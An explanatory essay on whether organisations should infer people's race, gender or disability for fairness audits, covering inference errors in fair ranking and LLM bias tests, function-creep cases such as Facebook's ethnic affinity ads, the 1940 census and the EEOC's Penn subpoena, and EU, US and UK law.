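When a company uses inferred labels to change its decisions, a wrong guess can make someone lose a place. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested an algorithm that LinkedIn developed for its recruiter search. The algorithm reorders a list so that each group's share of the top places roughly matches its share of the whole list. They ran it on lists of chess players, startup founders and horse riders, using race and gender labels from several inference tools.

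The reordered lists were often much closer to the original unfair ranking than to the ranking correct labels would have produced. With one tool, the chess ranking became less fair than the original. That tool had labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as white. The algorithm gave places meant for Hispanic men to other people, and Hispanic men ended up with fewer top places than before. The numbers are small, and the "true" race labels came from online workers who had looked at photographs. Still, Ghosh and colleagues advise developers not to use inferred labels in fair ranking unless they are extremely accurate.

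A later study is more favourable to defenders. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) tested six ways of making a prediction model fairer, using labels that were about 75% accurate. All six gave fairer predictions than no correction on all three datasets, measured by dividing the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable predictions by the other group's, so 1 means equal rates. On data about Twitter users, this ratio was 0.52 without correction, at best 0.73 with inferred gender and at best 0.94 with true gender.

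The two results are compatible because the later study compared two large groups, whereas Ghosh and colleagues looked at groups such as Hispanic men in a list of chess players, where a few mislabeled people can fill all the reserved places. A correction can narrow the overall gap between men and women without helping the women whom the tool labels as men, and can even make things worse for them. Defenders can reasonably say that a rough correction may be better than none for a big group, but critics can reply that it fails the people the tool already mislabels. This matters for Meta's adjustments to ad delivery, because Imana and colleagues could not tell whether the company allows for errors in its race estimates.

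### One model, several verdicts

Auditors can avoid guessing anyone's group by adding a cue associated with a group to a chatbot's prompt, as OpenAI did with names. The result then depends on which cue they choose.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three language models 14.8 million questions about health care, salaries and the law. They signalled the user's race or gender with a first name, an explicit statement or an earlier conversation by someone from that group. For race, they also rewrote questions in African American English. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race came out ahead, and the same was true for gender. An auditor who used only one cue would have contradicted the majority of cues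 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

Names seldom gave a result that differed from the majority, but dialect did in six of the nine comparisons for race. One reason is that the models often missed the signal. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for at most 36% of the prompts with names typical of Black Americans, and for under 2% of those with an earlier conversation. The signals also change other things about the prompt, such as its length and grammar. OLMo-2, an open model, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect shifted its answers more than those of the other two models.

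These findings strengthen the earlier doubt about whether swapping names can replace information about real users. They also fit the view of Hanna and colleagues that race is not a single property inside a person. If it were, and the models simply detected it, the different signs should have produced similar results. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several signs that people use and reporting each result separately. To choose those signs, researchers have to find out how Black users write to chatbots, which requires some users whose race they know.

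## Does the data stay inside the audit?

Most defences of demographic inference depend on a promise that an organisation will use its estimates only for the audit. Critics expect function creep, in which a marketing team, a thief or a government finds another use for the estimates.

This disagreement is mostly about facts, so history can help. Three episodes are relevant, although none began with a fairness audit.

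### Facebook's "ethnic affinity"

ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* describes an ad that reporters bought in Facebook's housing categories in October 2016. The ad targeted house hunters and excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. Since 1968, US law has banned housing ads that express a racial preference.

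Facebook had inferred these affinities from the pages and posts users liked, without asking their race. The company insisted that an affinity was not a race, although its advertising tool listed the categories under "Demographics". It had introduced them within the previous two years for "multicultural" marketing. A manager gave a harmless reason for letting advertisers exclude a group, which was that they might run a campaign in English without the Hispanic group to compare it with a campaign in Spanish.

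Two weeks later, Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook would disable the categories for housing, job and credit ads. In November 2017, ProPublica's reporters tried again and could still buy housing ads that excluded African Americans, Jews and people interested in wheelchair ramps. The 2022 settlement over biased ad delivery bars Meta from offering housing advertisers any targeting option that describes or relates to a trait the Fair Housing Act protects, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

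Facebook made these guesses to sell advertising, not to audit for fairness, so the episode doesn't show audit data being put to other uses. It does support a narrower worry that when a company attaches a guessed trait to a user's account and lets others select users by it, someone may use it to exclude people, even if the guess is wrong and the company doesn't intend it.

Meta's later race estimates are a closer test, because the company first described them as a way to measure fairness. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer of Meta's ad system, traces the company's 50% threshold for turning BISG probabilities into labels to a November 2021 white paper on assessing fairness by race. By January 2023 Meta was using race estimates to change who saw housing ads. In the Ally case, federal agencies also used estimates first to measure a gap and then to decide which borrowers should get money.

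In both cases, government agencies sought the new use to repair discrimination, which is very different from the abuse critics fear. But the cases also show that a company's claim that "we only measure" can stop being true within about 14 months, without anyone asking the people whose race it had estimated.

### The census and Japanese Americans

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Census Bureau quickly began tabulating where Japanese Americans lived, using answers from the 1940 census. The army used the counts for small areas to plan their removal from the West Coast. The government eventually confined about 120,000 people in camps, most of them US citizens.

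Census answers were confidential by law until March 1942, when Congress suspended that protection in the Second War Powers Act. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson later found records showing that in August 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, about a week after receiving the request.

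Interviewers for the 1940 census recorded each person's race, a form of ascription, rather than inferring it. The case therefore shows a risk common to all demographic records, and it is at least as strong an argument against asking people for their data as against estimating it. A company that surveys its customers creates a file of reliable answers, whereas it can delete estimates after each test.

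The case is still awkward for defenders of audits. A statute protected census answers more strongly than a company's privacy policy would, and Congress removed that protection within months of the attack. The army also did much of its planning with counts instead of names. A lender that publishes one error rate for all its Black borrowers does not reveal where any of them live, but a breakdown by neighbourhood could show where to find a small group. In 2002 and 2003 the Bureau prepared counts of people of Arab ancestry, by city and by ZIP code, for US customs officials. Those figures were already public, but their release still alarmed civil-rights groups.

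### The list of Jewish employees at Penn

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against discrimination at work, has been investigating whether the University of Pennsylvania exposed Jewish employees to a hostile environment. *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Trustees of the University of Pennsylvania*, an online summary from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, describes how the agency's demands developed.

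In July 2025 the agency subpoenaed records of complaints and the names of employees of Jewish faith or ancestry. Penn supplied three complaints without identifying information. The agency then asked about clubs and groups connected with Jewish religion or origin, and Penn sent material but declined to identify individual members. The agency again demanded names, this time including employees linked to Jewish studies, Jewish organisations and community events. Penn refused again, and in November 2025 the agency sued.

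Penn had offered instead to tell every employee that the agency wanted to hear about antisemitism and how to get in touch. This is close to self-identification, since people with something to report could come forward and everyone else would stay off the list. On March 31, 2026, Judge Gerald Pappert nevertheless ordered Penn to comply, although it could withhold which Jewish organisation each person belonged to. WHYY's *Federal judge orders Penn to turn over information on Jewish staffers* reports his reasoning that employees could refuse to take part, but the agency needed "the opportunity to talk to them directly".

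Penn and the Jewish groups on its side had compared the demand to those made in Nazi Germany. They told the court that letting regimes collect lists of Jewish people "has not boded well for their safety", Courthouse News reported. Pappert called the comparison "counterproductive", because the agency was trying to protect Jewish employees.

Penn never had to obey the order. Pappert paused it on April 27 while the university appealed (Cullen, 2026, *Penn Wins Freeze On EEOC Subpoena For Jewish Staff Info*). On July 23 the agency dropped the subpoena and Penn agreed to end its appeal, but the agency did not drop its wider investigation (Wiessner, 2026, *US agency drops bid to force Penn to provide names*). Several groups that had joined the case, including the American Association of University Professors, kept their own appeal going because they feared that the agency would cite the ruling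 against other universities. The federal appeals court vacated (cancelled) the order on October 6 (Whitford, 2026, *AAUP Nets Legal Victory Against EEOC in Penn Case*), but other judges still have to decide for themselves whether a similar demand is lawful.

In this case, the agency treated a job in Jewish studies or membership of a Jewish club as a sign that someone was Jewish. This inference was cruder than a statistical estimate, and it was not made for a fairness audit. Some professors of Jewish studies are not Jewish, and many Jewish employees belong to no Jewish club.

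The Penn case is an unusual example of function creep because the agency's stated purpose was to fight discrimination, which is also the purpose that defenders give for audits. The university kept its records to run departments and clubs, but the agency's demand would have turned them into what critics called a "registry", according to PhillyVoice's *Appeals court vacates order for Penn to submit list of Jewish students* (2026). Averages would not have satisfied the agency because it was looking for witnesses and needed to be able to contact them. A good purpose therefore does not guarantee that the data will stay anonymous.

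### What a guess adds to the risk

The census and Penn cases would be just as worrying if demographic inference did not exist, so an opponent of inference has to show that it adds a danger of its own.

A subpoena can only obtain records that exist. If an employee doesn't answer a question about her religion, her employer has no answer to hand over unless it has guessed one. A thief who copied the file would also get the guess, and might act on it whether or not it is right.

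How much this matters depends on the trait. Deleting race estimates makes them less convenient to obtain but does little to keep them secret, because anyone with a list of names and addresses can recreate them using BISG and public Census tables. A government that wanted a list of probable Hispanic residents would not need a lender's estimates, and a thief who stole the lender's customer file could produce them in an afternoon.

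The clues to a person's disability or sexuality, by contrast, are often in one company's logs, and outsiders may be unable to interpret them without a model that an auditor has trained to do so. Function creep is therefore a stronger objection to estimating disability or sexuality, which auditors seldom do, than to estimating race, which they do often.

Deleting the estimates after each test, as LinkedIn does, reduces both risks. But a court can order a company to keep data it promised to delete. In May 2025 a US judge hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, and the order stood for months. A company sued for discrimination might likewise have to keep its race estimates as evidence.

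### European law: a ban with an exception

Article 9 of the EU's GDPR prohibits organisations from processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, as well as data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, so the default is close to the view that organisations should ask. Another is a substantial public interest laid down in law. Data about a disability usually counts as health data. Article 9 does not list gender, so a company that guesses it from first names usually needs only an ordinary legal basis.

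Rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make it hard to avoid the ban by inferring sensitive data. In 2022 the Court considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which the authorities published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. It held that Article 9 covered the publication because a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, even though nobody had declared one. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 it ruled that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the buyer is the patient.

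None of these cases concerned a fairness audit, but a European lender that estimated race from surnames would now struggle to defend itself by arguing that it had used only ordinary data, that its estimates might be wrong, or that it had assigned probabilities rather than labels.

The EU's AI Act contains an exception for detecting bias, which originally covered only the providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of any other AI system or model. According to the preamble, this is because bias can come from the way an organisation uses a system, and because systems outside the high-risk category can also discriminate, for instance by scoring people's applications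 for public permits.

The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and must meet six conditions on top of the ordinary data protection rules:

1. No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits restrict re-use, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which typically replaces names with codes.
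3. Only authorised people can see the data, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. The organisation records why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Article 4a reflects the defenders' view that discrimination is worth measuring even if some privacy is lost. But conditions 2 to 5 are meant to keep the data inside the audit, so the legislators evidently took function creep seriously. Condition 1 also favours methods that don't require knowing any real person's group. A company that could test its chatbot by swapping the names of invented users would have to explain why that was not enough.

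The article does not distinguish between traits that people stated and traits that a company inferred. The duty to delete may still favour inference in practice. A company that asked its customers about their ethnicity would have to erase the answers and ask again for a later audit, whereas one that kept their names for billing could estimate their ethnicity from those names again.

Condition 4 could also hinder independent checking and outside help, such as Airbnb's research partner. European law distinguishes a contractor that acts on a company's instructions from a third party, so the condition may allow a hired auditor but probably not an independent researcher. The safeguard against leaks would then leave the company to check itself, the arrangement critics trust least.

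Two European data protection bodies objected to the wider exception while it was still a proposal. Pingen, in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*, calls the exception a central concern of the opinion they adopted in January 2026. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, lists sensitive data in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) among the areas where the final amendment weakens or complicates safeguards. Disabled people have interests on both sides, because biased AI can harm them but an audit would use their health data. The European Disability Forum's briefing (EDF, 2026) introduces the change by describing that harm.

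The exception already permits audits, but the Act's duty to look for bias in high-risk systems begins only in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 4a creates no duty for other systems. Permission alone may change little, since some companies prefer not to know whether they discriminate.

The AI Act is closer to the critics' position on faces and voices. It prohibits AI systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data in order to infer race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of these systems, which assign people to categories on the basis of biometric data. The ban does not include gender or disability, and it exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets, which probably leaves room for some audits.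 It does not cover Airbnb's method, because people rather than an AI system infer race from the photographs, although the GDPR still applies.

### American law: three answers

The United States has no single rule on inferring demographic data for audits. New York City bars it in one setting, Colorado's insurance regulator has proposed requiring it in another, and the federal government has been withdrawing from the kind of enforcement that made it useful.

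New York City requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares the rates at which the tool selects or scores people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The city's guidance does not allow auditors to use imputed or inferred demographic data. They must use records from real applicants or, if there are too few, test data. The summary must state how many people were left out because their group was unknown.

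Some argue that organisations should ask people for their race, gender or disability status instead of inferring it. Asking suits hiring, where American employers usually have the data already. But as with any survey, applicants who decline to answer drop out of the comparison, which can hide a gap between groups. The law does not require an audit by disability, so it leaves open how an employer should check for disability bias.

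A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023 the state's Division of Insurance published a draft testing rule for life insurers. Under the draft, insurers would estimate every applicant's race or ethnicity using the version of BISG that includes first names, then check whether Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants were approved less often or paid more than similar white applicants. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in price, would trigger further tests to find which data caused it.

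The draft takes the defenders' position more firmly than the EU does, because it would require insurers to make the estimates. It uses them to test a system and does not attach consequences to any one applicant's estimate. Its weakness is the fixed threshold. Averaging over uncertain estimates tends to shrink the measured gap, so an insurer could report a gap of four points, which is below the limit, when the true gap is several times larger.

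Much of the demand for race estimates came from disparate-impact law, under which a policy that treats everyone alike can still be illegal if it hurts one group more without good reason. The federal government has since retreated from enforcing it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give enforcement of disparate-impact liability a low priority, on the grounds that it pushes employers and businesses to consider race in order to avoid lawsuits, which is the anti-classification view. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that relied on disparate impact alone. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had estimated borrowers' race in the Ally case, proposed in November 2025 to stop recognising disparate impact in lending. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal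 money.

None of these steps forbids a company to audit itself, and an executive order cannot repeal the disparate-impact provision that Congress wrote into employment law in 1991, so employees can still sue. But the change affects both sides of the dispute over function creep. It weakens the defenders' case, since the IRS and Ally audits led to repairs under government pressure. It also removes one government use for anonymous averages. The EEOC gave up disparate-impact charges, which investigators can often support with group statistics, in the same autumn that it went to court to obtain names from Penn.

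### British law: measuring without deciding

Britain kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, with an exception that fits fairness audits well. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on race, religion, health or sexual orientation to review whether people get equal opportunity or treatment. They may not use the data to make decisions about a particular person, or rely on the exception if the processing is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. Anyone can write to an organisation and tell it to stop processing their data for this purpose.

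The exception therefore puts into law the distinction between measuring a gap and treating individuals differently, and it gives people a right to refuse. Meta's ad system would have trouble qualifying for the exception. The right to refuse works well when an organisation has asked people for the information, but someone whose ethnicity a company has estimated without telling them is unlikely to write in to object.

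Under guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces these rules, an organisation that deliberately infers ethnicity or health is generally handling special category data, even if the inference is uncertain. A list of customers' surnames does not count merely because some names suggest an ethnic origin.

The regulator was blunter in a November 2024 report on its audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools. It found that some tools inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, instead of asking. It judged the inferences too inaccurate for monitoring bias, and found that companies often made them without a lawful basis or the candidates' knowledge. It told the companies to collect accurate information directly. It also found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. The regulator did not report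 that these filters used labels made for bias monitoring, but the finding explains why critics worry about sensitive labels in a product whose customers might want to filter by them.

### What evidence would settle it

No one stole or sold estimates made for a fairness audit in any of these episodes. That is only mildly reassuring, because a company that reused such estimates internally would have little reason to announce it. Companies have reused other data that people gave for their own protection. In 2022 Twitter paid a $150 million penalty after it targeted advertising with phone numbers and email addresses that users had supplied to secure their accounts.

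European regulators could start by counting how many reported data breaches exposed inferred sensitive attributes, and recording how old the data was. The GDPR requires organisations to report most breaches within 72 hours. If nearly all the exposed estimates had been kept for years, that would support defenders of inference who insist on quick deletion. Breaches of freshly computed estimates would weaken their case, since no deletion schedule could prevent those.

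Repurposing is harder to see from outside, but Article 4a now obliges organisations to document who had access to the data. Inspectors could sample those records to check for people outside the audit team, and should do the same for data that people stated themselves. If stated and inferred data leave the audit team equally often, function creep is a reason to control all demographic records better, but not a reason to prefer asking people over inferring. If inferred data leaves more often, perhaps because staff feel less bound by a promise that the people it describes never heard, advocates of self-identification would have a strong new argument.

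An inspector could test whether a company deletes its estimates of customers' race, gender or disability by adding invented customers with distinctive names to its files before an audit. Months later, she could search backups, marketing lists and the training data of other models for estimates about them. Finding any would prove that the deletion had failed. Finding none at one company would prove little, but finding none at dozens would be hard for critics to dismiss.

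Government demands may be the hardest to count. The public learned about the Penn subpoena because the university refused and the agency took it to court. A company that received a similar request and complied might never mention it. Large technology companies already publish how often governments ask for users' data. They could also report how many of those requests concerned race, religion, health or sexuality, and whether the company had inferred that information.
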